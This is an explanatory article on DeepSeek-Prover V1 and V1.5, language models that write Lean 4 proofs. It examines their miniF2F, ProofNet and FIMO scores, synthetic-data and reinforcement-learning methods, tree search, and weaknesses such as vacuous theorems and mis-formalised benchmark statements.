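# DeepSeek-Prover V1 and V1.5: the 2024 open-model records in Lean theorem proving

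## Machine-checked proofs in Lean, and the scores before May 2024

DeepSeek-Prover (V1) and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 are language models that write mathematical proofs in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. In Lean, people state theorems and write proofs as code, and a computer checks every step. The Chinese company DeepSeek published V1 in May 2024 and V1.5 in August 2024, and anyone can download either model. Both have about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model.

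DeepSeek reported that V1 proved 50.0% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of formalized school and competition problems, and that V1.5 proved 63.5%. Each figure was the best for Lean when it came out. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists a later system that proved 243 of the 244 problems, which leaves the test little room to measure further progress. The best earlier Lean score that DeepSeek cited in May 2024 was 41.0%. Judging the improvement from 41.0% to 50.0% requires some knowledge of Lean and of how researchers count attempts.

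### What Lean checks

A small program called the kernel checks every inference in a Lean proof and rejects the proof if any inference fails. It catches gaps that a human reader might overlook, so it does not matter who wrote the proof. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) explain in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* that the user has to trust only the kernel and make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Most proofs draw on Mathlib, the community library of mathematics formalized in Lean, whose theorems a new proof can call by name.

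Here is a problem from the 2021 AMC 12, an American high-school competition. A teacher examines two classes. The morning class averages 84 and the afternoon class 70, and the morning class has three quarters as many students as the afternoon class. What do all the students average together? The answer is 76. In an appendix, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, print the proof that V1 found:

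```
theorem amc12b_2021_p4 (m a : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < m ∧ 0 < a)
    (h₁ : ↑m / ↑a = (3 : ℝ) / 4) :
    (84 * ↑m + 70 * ↑a) / (↑m + ↑a) = (76 : ℝ) := by
  have h₂ := h₀.1.ne'
  have h₃ := h₀.2.ne'
  field_simp at h₂ h₃ ⊢
  ring_nf
  norm_num
  rw [div_eq_inv_mul] at h₁
  field_simp at h₁
  linarith
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. It introduces m and a, the numbers of students in the morning and afternoon classes, as natural numbers. The hypothesis h₀ is that neither class is empty, and h₁ gives the ratio of m to a. The claim is that the overall average equals 76. The small arrows convert natural numbers to real numbers so that division works in the usual way. The statement already contains the answer, so the model only has to prove that 76 is correct.

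The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that transform what is left to prove. After each one Lean records the tactic state: the hypotheses available and the goals still open. At the start of this proof the state looks like this:

```
m a : ℕ
h₀ : 0 < m ∧ 0 < a
h₁ : ↑m / ↑a = 3 / 4
⊢ (84 * ↑m + 70 * ↑a) / (↑m + ↑a) = 76
```

The sign ⊢ separates what the proof may use from the goal it must prove. The two `have` lines add the facts that m and a are not zero. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so `field_simp`, a tactic that clears denominators, can cancel a quantity only where there is proof that it is not zero. Clearing the denominators turns the goal into 84m + 70a = 76(m + a), which simplifies to 8m = 6a. `ring_nf` and `norm_num` tidy the arithmetic. The next two lines clear the fractions in h₁, which leaves 4m = 3a. Doubling that equation gives the goal, so `linarith`, a tactic for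 linear equations and inequalities, can complete the proof, and Lean displays "No goals".

A tactic can also split a goal. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of deriving n + k ≤ m + k from n ≤ m by induction on k. The tactic `induction k` replaces the goal with two, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1, and the proof must cover both.

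Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal without a proof. Lean prints a warning when a proof contains it, and anyone scoring a model has to reject such proofs. Lean doesn't warn when a formal statement fails to match the problem in words. People have to catch these mismatches, and they have often missed them. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies in more than half of the miniF2F problems.

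### One tactic at a time, or the whole proof at once

In proof-step generation, the model takes the current tactic state as input and generates the next tactic. Lean runs it and returns either a new state or an error. Many tactics may look plausible at any point, so a search program explores several partial proofs. Later systems followed the search method of GPT-f, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2020. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes the method. The states form a tree with tactics as its branches. The program picks the unexplored state with the highest score, samples several next tactics from the model, runs them in the proof assistant and adds the resulting states to the tree. It repeats these steps until it finds a proof or exhausts its budget. A state's score is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the tactics leading there, so the search favours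 sequences of tactics with high probability under the model.

In whole-proof generation, the model writes all the tactics in one go from the statement, and Lean checks the result afterwards. This needs much less communication between model and checker than working step by step. But as Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, later tactics depend on states the model never sees, and one wrong guess early on can ruin everything after it. In the proof above, V1 wrote `linarith` without seeing what the previous seven lines had done to the goal. V1 uses only whole-proof generation, while V1.5 combines it with the step-by-step approach.

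Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of the task, here theorems with their proofs. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that earn a reward, such as for a proof that Lean accepts. In expert iteration, the model tries to prove many theorems, the proofs that Lean verifies are added to the training data, and the retrained model tries again.

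### The problems

*MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) contains 488 problems, split into validation and test sets of 244 each with the same mix of types and levels. Of the test problems, 130 come from MATH, a collection of competition exercises with five grades of difficulty, 45 from the AMC, 15 from the AIME (a harder American competition) and 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The remaining 34 are custom exercises in algebra, number theory and induction. Geometry and combinatorics are largely missing because they were still hard to formalize in 2021. Each test problem is worth 0.41 percentage points, so V1's score of 50.0% corresponds to 122 problems solved.

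These problems vary widely in difficulty. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) reports that some have one-line proofs while others may need more than a thousand lines, and a percentage score doesn't show which kind a system has solved. Zheng and colleagues proved 44 of the 244 problems with a search that worked through a fixed list of tactics and used no language model. Those proofs averaged fewer than two tactics. GPT-f scored 24.6% with a single search, which is only about 16 more problems. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that writing the answer into the statement, as in the exam problem, sometimes makes a problem much easier, and that many IMO problems are of this kind.

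*ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) contains 371 exercises, mostly from undergraduate textbooks, in real and complex analysis, linear algebra, abstract algebra, topology and number theory. A typical one asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow subgroup. These exercises draw on a large body of theory, whereas olympiad problems demand ingenuity with a few elementary facts. Models may have seen Mathlib in training, so the team left out statements that were already in the library or likely to enter it. They tested models on translating between ordinary language and Lean, but not on proving. The V1.5 paper splits the exercises into 185 validation and 186 test problems, so each test problem is worth 0.54 percentage points.

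FIMO is the hardest of the three collections. *FIMO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses algebra and number theory problems from the IMO shortlists of 2006 to 2021, the pools of proposed problems from which each year's olympiad paper is chosen. GPT-4 translated the problems into Lean, with up to five rounds of corrections based on Lean's error messages and human feedback, and the team checked the surviving statements by hand. This produced 149 statements from 245 candidates, 89 in algebra and 60 in number theory. (The V1 paper gives the total as 149 in one place and 148 in others.) GPT-4 proved none of them in DeepSeek's tests.

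### What a score means at a given budget

The usual measure is pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts is a valid proof. This measure makes sense because Lean checks each attempt automatically, so a model can produce thousands of wrong proofs for every right one without anyone having to read them.

But K matters a lot. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With the same model, a proof that turns up once in 1,000 tries has about a 12% chance of appearing at K = 128 and a 99.97% chance at K = 8,192, and is practically certain to appear at K = 65,536. Even a one-in-a-million proof has a 6% chance of appearing in 65,536 attempts.

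GPT-f proved more problems when it ran more searches on each one. OpenAI researchers retrained it in 2022 by expert iteration on statements of varying difficulty, a method they called curriculum learning. According to the V1 paper's table, the retrained system proved 29.6% of the miniF2F test problems with one search per problem, 34.5% with eight and 36.6% with 64. Using 64 times the computation therefore raised the score by seven percentage points, or 17 problems.

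Comparing different kinds of system is harder still, because the unit changes. In the V1.5 paper, Xin and colleagues count complete proofs for whole-proof generation. For searches like GPT-f's, they write the budget as N × S × T, where N is the number of searches, S the tactics sampled at each expansion, and T the expansions per search. GPT-f's largest budget, 64 × 8 × 512, comes to 262,144 single tactics, while a budget of 64 for GPT-4 means 64 entire proofs. For Monte-Carlo tree search, which also uses results from earlier branches to decide where to look next, they multiply the number of searches by the number of model calls. The totals are still not directly comparable, since a proof may contain one tactic or twenty.

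The published search budgets also sometimes differ. Zheng and colleagues, who ran the original GPT-f on miniF2F, allowed 128 expansions of 16 tactics per search, but the V1 paper lists the same scores under 512 expansions of 8 tactics.

### The scores to beat

The table gives the main Lean results on the miniF2F test set before V1, mostly from the comparisons in the two DeepSeek papers.

| System | Year | Style | Budget per problem | Score |
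|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tactics, no language model | 2021 | step by step | one search | 18.0% |
| GPT-f | 2021 | step by step | 8 searches | 29.2% |
| GPT-f with curriculum learning | 2022 | step by step | 64 × 8 × 512 | 36.6% |
| Hypertree Proof Search | 2022 | step by step | 64 × 5,000 | 41.0% |
| ReProver | 2023 | step by step | one search | 25.0% or 26.5% |
| Llemma 7B | 2023 | step by step | 1 × 32 × 100 | 26.2% |
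| COPRA with GPT-4 | 2023 | step by step | 60 model calls | 26.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | whole proof | 64 proofs | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base 7B | 2024 | whole proof | 128 proofs | 27.5% |

The best scores before May 2024 came from older systems such as Hypertree Proof Search, released by Meta in 2022, whose model had only 600 million parameters. It used a form of Monte-Carlo tree search in which a second model, the critic, estimated the chance of proving each goal. When a tactic left several subgoals, the program multiplied their estimates, because all of them had to be proved. The system also kept learning from its own searches.

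Llemma, an open model for general mathematics, was more than ten times larger than GPT-f with curriculum learning but scored well below it. Llemma's 34-billion-parameter version scored 25.8%, solving one problem fewer than the 7-billion version, so size alone did not help. Much of the gap between Llemma and GPT-f probably comes from the number of searches. With a single search, roughly what Llemma had, GPT-f was only about three points ahead.

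The table is a rough comparison for other reasons too. The older systems worked in Lean 3, whereas DeepSeek used Lean 4 translations of the problems. *Llemma* (2023) notes this difference for ReProver, a system that looks up relevant Mathlib theorems before proposing a tactic. The GPT-4 figure of 23.0% comes from DeepSeek's own test of the bare model, and others got higher scores with GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues list 30.7% for a February 2024 version of COPRA, a program that steers GPT-4 through a proof. That version added retrieval and an informal proof written by the model. The V1.5 paper also gives 43.4% for InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, an open model that is missing from V1's table. The paper gives no release date for the model, so 41.0% may not have been the top Lean score throughout the period before V1.

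Scores were higher in Isabelle, another proof assistant. It has strong automation, notably Sledgehammer, which passes a goal to external automatic provers. Several groups had language models turn an informal proof into an outline in Isabelle, then used this automation to fill the gaps. *LEGO-Prover* (2023), which also builds a library of proved lemmas for reuse, reached 50.0% on the miniF2F test with 100 attempts per problem. *Lyra* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automatically replaced failing tactics, fed Isabelle's error messages back to GPT-4, and reached 51.2% with 200 attempts.

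The informal proofs behind these two scores, however, were written by people. With informal proofs from GPT-4, LEGO-Prover fell to 45.5% and Lyra to 47.9%. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), an earlier Isabelle project, warns that Lean and Isabelle scores are not directly comparable because the tactics and automation differ so much. The table in V1 leaves out the Isabelle systems, although V1's first author, Huajian Xin, was also an author of Lyra. The DeepSeek records were therefore records for Lean. When V1 reached 50.0%, Isabelle systems guided by human-written proofs had been at about that level for more than half a year.

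## Version 1: how the synthetic proofs were made and what they added

Few people write Lean, so there are few Lean proofs to train a model on. DeepSeek got about 238 million tokens (word fragments) of proofs from Mathlib, whereas DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, the general mathematics model that V1 started from, had already been trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text. To get more Lean proofs, DeepSeek had the model write formal problems and proofs, and kept the proofs that Lean accepted.

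In an interview for TechTalks' *DeepSeek-Prover uses synthetic data to boost theorem proving in LLMs* (2024), V1's first author, Huajian Xin, compared V1's approach with that of AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that also learned from synthetic proofs. AlphaGeometry works in a language made for geometry, while V1 translates problems that people had already written into Lean, whose library covers many fields.

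### From web page to Lean statement

Xin and colleagues scraped 869,659 high-school and undergraduate problems from online exercises, exams and competitions. They concentrated on algebra and number theory because problems with explicit conditions and a definite goal are easier to formalize than those that need elaborate definitions.

DeepSeekMath-Base was bad at this translation at first, so the team fine-tuned it on MMA, a dataset GPT-4 had produced by describing formal statements from Mathlib in ordinary language. The fine-tuned model was then given each scraped problem with its answer and wrote a Lean statement. *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization* (2023), the paper behind MMA, warns that language models readily produce well-formed statements that do not mean what the original problem means.

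Two filters followed. In the first, the model graded every statement as excellent, good, above average, fair or poor, and the team discarded the bottom two grades to get rid of trivial statements. The team prompted the model to translate the Lean code back into words, then judge the statement's relevance to current research, depth, links with other fields, value to the Lean community and novelty. These are odd criteria for school exercises, and none of them concerns whether the statement matches the scraped problem. The team reports that the grades agreed with human intuition but gives no figures.

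The second filter looked for contradictory hypotheses. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion at all from such hypotheses, and the theorem is vacuous. To find these cases, the model replaced the conclusion with `False` and tried to prove that. Here is the paper's example:

```
example (θ : ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ z : ℂ, z^2 = -1 ∧ z^3 = -1 ∧ z^6 = 1)
    (h₁ : Real.tan θ = 2 * Real.sqrt 3) : False := by
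  simpa using h₀ 1
```

The original conclusion was θ = 5π/3. Under h₀, every complex number squares to −1. The one-line proof applies h₀ to the number 1, which gives 1 = −1, so the filter rejects the statement. The statement was worth discarding anyway, because the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3 and the theorem would be false without h₀.

After both filters, 712,073 statements remained. Later work suggests that a filter like the second misses most unfaithful statements. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined the same test with a search for counterexamples and ran both on 1,527 statements already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 47 statements the tests flagged, only two were labelled faithful, but the tests caught only about one in twenty of the unfaithful statements. Most of the others were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, and no test of the formal statement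 alone will detect that error.

### Proving a statement or its negation

The team found that at least 20% of the surviving statements were incorrect. An ordinary search would run to its limit on each of these, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that a statement is false. V1 ran two searches at once, one for a proof of the statement and one for a proof of its negation, and stopped both as soon as either succeeded. A proof that a statement is false is still a valid proof, so the team trained the model on those too.

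This does not settle every bad statement, including one in the paper itself. The model had rejected a problem about the determinant D of the matrix with rows (a, b, c), (1, 4, 9) and (3, 1, 2), because the hypothesis gave D the same value for all nonzero a, b and c. Xin and colleagues offer a corrected version, which says that D² = 154 for any nonzero a, b and c. The correction is false, because D = −a + 25b − 11c, so a = b = c = 1 gives D = 13 and D² = 169. The equation holds for some other values, such as b = c = 1 and a = 14 − √154. If the negation also has to hold for all a, b and c, as the paper's notation suggests, then neither the corrected statement nor its negation has a proof, and both searches run to their limit.

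The team ran the whole process as expert iteration, with new translations, grades and proofs in each round, until further rounds brought no gains. This produced 8,066,621 proofs of 712,073 statements, about eleven per statement. The paper doesn't explain this ratio, but repeated rounds of translation probably account for much of it.

### A vacuous theorem that got through

The paper's appendix prints three theorems from this process with their proofs. The first comes from a problem about f(x) = x³ − ax − 1. It asks the reader to show that if f(x) ≤ 0 only when x is below −1 or above 1, then a = 3. The Lean version is:

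```
example (a : ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ x, f x = x ^ 3 - a * x - 1) :
    (∀ x, f x ≤ 0 → x ∈ Set.Iio (-1) ∪ Set.Ioi 1) → a = 3
```

`Set.Iio (-1)` is the set of numbers below −1, and `Set.Ioi 1` is the set of numbers above 1. Xin and colleagues present this as an accurate translation, and it does follow the words of the problem. But the problem itself is flawed, because no value of a satisfies its condition. At x = 0 the function equals −1 whatever a is, so f(0) ≤ 0, yet 0 is neither below −1 nor above 1. A claim of the form "if this condition holds, then a = 3" is therefore true, but it would also be true with any other number in place of 3.

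Readers can check this in V1's proof, which applies the condition at 0, 1 and −1. At 1 the condition forces a to be negative, and at −1 it forces a to be greater than 2. `linarith` finishes the proof from this contradiction, so the same steps would also prove that a = 4.

The second filter missed the problem because the impossible condition is in the goal, after the final colon. The filter replaces the goal with `False`, which removes the condition and leaves only h₀, a hypothesis that defines f and contradicts nothing. If the translation had listed the condition as a second hypothesis, V1's own proof would have exposed the contradiction. The negation search doesn't catch the problem either, because the theorem is true.

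The second printed theorem is also trivial. It states that, for two functions F and f built from binomial coefficients and every n ≥ 2, there is a k such that, if f(k) = n(n − 1)/2, then there is an m such that, if F(m) = n(n − 1)/2, m = k. Choosing m = k makes this true for any functions. The paper calls the formalization "semantically faithful and effective". The third theorem, about dot products of vectors, is sound.

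Three examples are too few to estimate how many of the eight million proofs are vacuous, but the team chose them to illustrate successful translation. A newer check in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces the goal with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the finished proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used its goal. This check would probably also miss the theorem about `a`, because the proof opens with `intro`, a tactic that needs an implication to work on. The paper acknowledges that none of its checks is perfect.

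### Which parts of the process helped

Xin and colleagues trained several versions of the model to compare training choices. The table gives each version's score on the miniF2F test, with 128 attempts per problem, and how many of the 244 problems it solved.

| Comparison | Training data | Score | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | none added | 27.5% | 67 |
| Source | Mathlib, 0.238 billion tokens | 31.2% | 76 |
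| | autoformalized, 3.108 billion tokens | 42.6% | 104 |
| Grade | above average or better | 42.6% | 104 |
| | fair or poor | 38.1% | 93 |
| Iteration | 0 | 34.0% | 83 |
| | 1 | 39.3% | 96 |
| | 2 | 41.4% | 101 |
| | 3 | 45.1% | 110 |
| | 4 | 46.3% | 113 |
| Number of examples | 1,000 | 24.2% | 59 |
| | 10,000 | 32.0% | 78 |
| | 100,000 | 37.7% | 92 |
| | 1,000,000 | 38.1% | 93 |
| | 8,066,621 | 40.2% | 98 |

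The clearest result is the distance from the starting point to iteration 4. With the same base model and the same number of attempts, V1's training raised the count from 67 problems to 113. Chance in sampling can't explain that. When DeepSeek measured V1 again for the V1.5 paper, Xin and colleagues got 46.1% at 128 attempts, with a standard deviation of half a point. (That figure covers luck in sampling proofs. It does not cover luck in training, and the V1 paper gives only one score for each row.)

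The comparison with Mathlib is harder to interpret. The model trained on autoformalized data proved 28 more problems, but it had 13 times as much data, so this experiment alone doesn't separate the effect of quantity from that of kind. In the last block of the table, a model trained on 100,000 synthetic examples proved 92 problems, 16 more than the Mathlib model. Those examples would need to average nearly 2,400 tokens each to match the Mathlib data in size, and the printed ones are far shorter. So the kind of data probably mattered as well as the amount. This is not very surprising, since the synthetic data resembles miniF2F much more closely than Mathlib does.

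To test the grades, the team trained on equal amounts of high-graded and low-graded data, which makes this the best controlled of the four comparisons. The model trained on high-graded data solved 11 more problems than the one trained on low-graded data. Even the low-graded data, which DeepSeek discarded, led to 26 more solved problems than the starting point. It remains unclear what the grades measured. The grading prompt included examples from miniF2F's validation set, so the model may simply have given higher grades to statements that resembled the benchmark.

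Each iteration brought both more data and a stronger model to produce it, and the paper doesn't separate their effects. Gains on the test set had nearly stopped by iteration 4, but those on the validation set had not. The validation score rose from 38.1% to 59.4%, and its lead over the test score widened from 4 points to 13. The validation examples in the grading prompt may have contributed to this gap, but it isn't unique to V1. GPT-f with curriculum learning has a similar one, scoring 47.3% on validation and 36.6% on test.

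Xin and colleagues conclude that performance rises steadily with each multiplication of the training data. On the test set, though, most of the rise came early, and going from 100,000 examples to more than eight million added six solved problems. With only 1,000 examples, the model did worse than with no extra training. The run on all 8,066,621 examples scored 40.2%, while the final V1 scored 46.3% with the same number of attempts, and the paper doesn't say how the two training runs differed.

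### 50% or 52%

V1 proved 30.0% of the miniF2F test problems with a single greedy attempt, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. With 64 attempts it reached 46.3%, 13 problems above the older Lean record of 41.0%. More attempts helped little after that. The score was still 46.3% at 128 attempts, then rose to 48.8% at 8,192 and 50.0% at 65,536, a gain of nine problems from 1,024 times as many attempts.

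The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 52% "cumulatively", but the paper doesn't define the term. It presumably counts every problem that DeepSeek proved in any of its runs, which would add five problems to the 122 behind the 50.0%. Without a stated number of attempts, nobody can compare the 52% fairly with another system's score. DeepSeek seems to have come to the same view. The model card repeats the abstract's 52% but lists 50.0% in its results table, and the V1.5 paper also uses 50.0%. *Advancing Theorem Proving in LLMs Through Large-Scale Synthetic Data* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a later version for a NeurIPS workshop, gives 50% in the abstract itself.

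Many of these proofs rely on Lean's automation. According to the V1.5 paper, V1 often strung together high-level tactics to force a solution, without the intermediate steps a person would write. For instance, its proof that (1 + x)ⁿ ≥ 1 + nx sets up an induction and does the rest with two powerful tactics.

### The five olympiad problems

V1 also proved four of the FIMO problems with 100 attempts each, and a fifth with 4,096. The paper prints two of these five proofs, and both depend on mistakes in the formal statements, so the result is less impressive than five proofs of correctly stated olympiad shortlist problems would have been for a small model in 2024. The paper reports no score on ProofNet.

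In one problem, a function f on the positive integers has the property that, for all x and y, the numbers x, f(y) and f(y + f(x) − 1) are the sides of a proper triangle. The task is to show that f(x) = x. The Lean version uses the natural numbers, which include 0. When x = 0, one side has length zero, and the triangle inequalities then require each of the other two sides to be longer than the other, which is impossible. V1's proof begins by setting x and y to 0. DeepSeek's test for contradictory hypotheses would have rejected this statement if it had been applied to the benchmark.

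The other problem asks for a fraction a/b between √n and √(n + 1), with b no larger than √n + 1. For n = 2, the fraction must lie between about 1.41 and 1.73, so 3/2 works. In the Lean version, both the square roots and the division round down to whole numbers. Both roots of the n = 2 case become 1, so 1/1 satisfies the statement. V1 solved every case this way, using the rounded-down root of n as a and 1 as b.

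Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) later found about 20 faulty statements in FIMO, as they report in *Discover and Prove*. Their Lean 4 version of FIMO restricts the triangle problem to positive integers and uses real square roots in the other problem. They also note that no public Lean 4 version existed before theirs, so outsiders had no shared set of statements on which to repeat V1's test. The two published proofs are not evidence of olympiad-level ability, though the other three may be fine.

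### Were test problems in the training data?

The V1 paper describes scraping and cleaning the problems, but neither its main text nor its appendix describes removing those that also appear in miniF2F or FIMO. Some overlap seems likely, because DeepSeek was collecting the kind of material that miniF2F draws on. If a test problem was in the scraped set, the model could have searched for its proof during training and learned from any success before being tested on it. The proof would still be valid, but the score would be a weaker measure of how well V1 handles new problems, and the stated number of attempts would leave out those made in training.

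Complete proofs of at least 84 of the 244 test problems were also on GitHub, according to *miniCTX* (2024). The benchmark's original repository held 72 of them, written in Lean 3. Some of these proofs may have been in DeepSeekMath-Base's training data, but that model scored only 27.5%, so such exposure alone is unlikely to explain V1's rise to 46.3%.

Developers now routinely check for overlap between training data and test problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes five stages of checks, which also cover theorems that are identical except for their wording and proofs that differ only in their names. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) reports 16 miniF2F test problems in its training corpus before removal, counting only confirmed matches. That figure comes from a different corpus and can't be applied to V1, but it gives a sense of scale. Removing 16 problems from V1's 122 would leave 106, or 43.4%,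 still above the earlier Lean record of 41.0%.

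## Version 1.5: reinforcement learning and tree search, with their measured effects

V1 wrote each proof without seeing the intermediate tactic states. For V1.5, DeepSeek trained the model to read these states, added reinforcement learning, and built a search program that continues from the valid part of a failed proof. DeepSeek published a model from each of three training stages (V1.5-Base, V1.5-SFT and V1.5-RL), and Xin and colleagues tested all three, which helps show what each stage contributed.

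### Comments and tactic states in the training data

The first stage further pre-trained DeepSeekMath-Base on code and mathematical text, with an emphasis on the formal languages Lean, Isabelle and Metamath. This seems to have helped little on its own. The resulting model, V1.5-Base, solved 29.7% of the miniF2F test problems when given three example proofs in its prompt and 128 attempts per problem. DeepSeekMath-Base had scored 27.5% in the V1 paper, though the prompts may have differed.

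Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the score to 50.4%. The training set contained 9,645,000 sequences from V1's synthetic theorems, Mathlib, Lean Workbook (a collection of machine-translated problems), and the validation sets of miniF2F and ProofNet. As with V1, the team used expert iteration to collect more proofs. Between rounds, DeepSeek-Coder V2, a much larger model with 236 billion parameters, added comments in ordinary language, with a full solution at the top of each proof and a short explanation before each tactic. The comments were meant to make the model plan its proofs instead of stringing together powerful tactics as V1 had done. Users can get proofs with or without comments by changing the prompt.

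The team also inserted Lean's tactic states into the training proofs as comments. V1.5 learned to predict these states and to continue proofs from them. During a search, Lean supplies the actual state, so the model doesn't have to predict it.

Training on the validation sets is legitimate, but it makes scores on those problems much less informative, so only the test scores fairly measure how V1.5 handles new problems. On ProofNet, for example, V1.5-Base at 128 attempts scored lower on the validation problems (6.6%) than on the test problems (9.7%). After fine-tuning, the model scored higher on validation (19.9%) than on test (15.9%).

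Unlike the V1 paper, the V1.5 paper describes a check for test problems in the fine-tuning data. No Lean statement in the training set starts from the same tactic state as a test statement. This check catches exact repeats, but probably not the same problem formalized differently. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have been trained on some of the problems in natural language.

The team ran each training stage three times, tested the model on the miniF2F test set every 100 steps, and kept the version with the best results. They then measured that version again with fresh attempts. This removes the effect of luck in sampling proofs, but not the advantage of picking a version that happens to suit these 244 problems. That advantage is probably small, because the candidates from the three runs scored within about a point of each other.

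### Reinforcement learning from Lean's verdicts

In the last training stage, the model wrote proofs and received a reward of 1 for each proof Lean accepted and 0 for each it rejected. DeepSeek used about 4,500 theorems from the fine-tuning data, chosen because V1.5-SFT could prove them on some attempts but not on others. The model wrote 32 proofs at a time for each theorem.

The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each proof with the others in its group and gives it a score called the advantage:

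advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose Lean accepts 8 of the 32 proofs. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct proof gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct proofs and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. To keep these changes small, the training objective stops counting changes in a token's probability beyond a set ratio, and it adds a penalty that grows as the model moves away from V1.5-SFT.

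PPO, the older method that GRPO modifies, needs a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

If all 32 proofs succeed, or none do, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025), which later repeated this training stage with its own data, points out that the model then learns nothing from the group's rewards. This is why DeepSeek picked theorems of moderate difficulty. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages in groups with very few successes or very few failures. A single correct proof among 32 gets +5.57, more than three times the +1.73 in the example above. A single wrong proof among 32 gets −5.57, while each of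 the 31 correct ones gets only +0.18.

With 128 attempts per problem, reinforcement learning raised the miniF2F score from 50.4% to 51.6%, a gain of about three problems. Both figures are averages of 16 test runs with a standard deviation of about half a point, so sampling luck probably doesn't explain the gain.

### Continuing from a failed proof

In one of the paper's examples, from the 2002 AMC 12, the task is to show that the roots of (2x + 3)(x − 4) + (2x + 3)(x − 6) = 0 add up to 7/2. V1.5 set out to prove that the roots are −3/2 and 5, and correctly split the problem into the cases 2x + 3 = 0 and 2x − 10 = 0. It then tried to finish the first case with `linarith`, which works only with numbers that have an order from smaller to larger. Lean rejected the proof because the Lean statement is about complex numbers, which have no such order.

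Under V1's method, the whole attempt would have been useless. V1.5's search program keeps the tactics before the first error and discards the rest. Another attempt can continue from those tactics and try `linear_combination (1 / 2) * h1`, which halves the equation 2x + 3 = 0 and doesn't require the numbers to be ordered. The paper also shows a proof with this line that Lean accepts.

The program stores the valid tactics in a tree like GPT-f's, with tactic states as its nodes. If two tactics lead from a node to the same state, they share a branch. The program can resume from any node, which is important because Lean accepts tactics that lead to dead ends, so a proof can go wrong well before the first error.

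To resume, the program gives the model the proof so far, with the current tactic state as a comment, and the model writes the rest. In a problem from the 1983 AIME, the state showed the remaining goal, 12(x sin x) ≤ 9(x² sin² x) + 4. The model wrote in a comment that this is equivalent to (3x sin x − 2)² ≥ 0 and finished the proof with one tactic.

### Rewarding new tactic states

Monte-Carlo tree search decides where to resume by repeating three steps:

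1. **Selection:** The program starts at the root of the tree. At each node it either moves to one of the branches or stops and resumes the proof there.
2. **Expansion:** The model writes the rest of the proof and Lean checks it. If the proof fails, the program adds the valid new tactics to the tree, often several at once.
3. **Backpropagation:** The program records the result for every choice it made on the way down, which influences later selections.

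DeepSeek's tree search, RMaxTS, gives a reward of 1 whenever an attempt adds at least one new node to the tree, so it favours places where the model is still producing new tactic states. Rewarding only complete proofs would give the search no guidance, because it ends as soon as it finds a proof and every earlier reward would be 0. The pseudocode in the conference version of the paper reverses the new-node condition, evidently a misprint.

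A new state isn't always progress, since proving an irrelevant fact also creates one. In *LEAN-GitHub*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that more than half of the states in their large searches were duplicates, often with the same hypotheses under different names. To detect such duplicates, they renamed the hypotheses in a standard way. The V1.5 paper doesn't mention such a step, so RMaxTS may sometimes reward a renamed duplicate as a new state.

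At each node, the program picks the option with the highest value of

W / N + √(2 ln(ΣN) / N)

where N is the number of times it has chosen that option, W is the total reward from those visits, and ΣN adds up the visits to all options at the node. The first term is the average reward. The second is a bonus for options that the program has rarely tried. This is the ordinary upper confidence bound, known as UCB1.

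The ordinary bound gives old and new results equal weight, which suits poorly rewards that become rarer as a branch runs out of new states. RMaxTS multiplies each old result by 0.99 for every later visit to the same option, in both W and N. A result from 100 visits ago counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of a new one. The effective number of visits is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ..., which never exceeds 100, so the bonus never shrinks to zero.

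For example, suppose 1,000 visits to a branch all produced new states and the next 100 produced none. The ordinary average would still be 0.91, but the discounted average would be 0.37. Discounting therefore makes the program switch to other branches sooner.

### From 50.0% to 63.5% on miniF2F

The table shows how the miniF2F test score rose from V1 to the full V1.5 system. A budget of 16 × 6,400 is 102,400 generations per problem.

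| System | Score at 128 attempts | Largest budget | Score at that budget | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 46.1% | 16 × 4,096 | 50.0% | 122 |
| V1.5-SFT | 50.4% | 16 × 6,400 | 57.4% | 140 |
| V1.5-RL | 51.6% | 16 × 6,400 | 60.2% | 147 |
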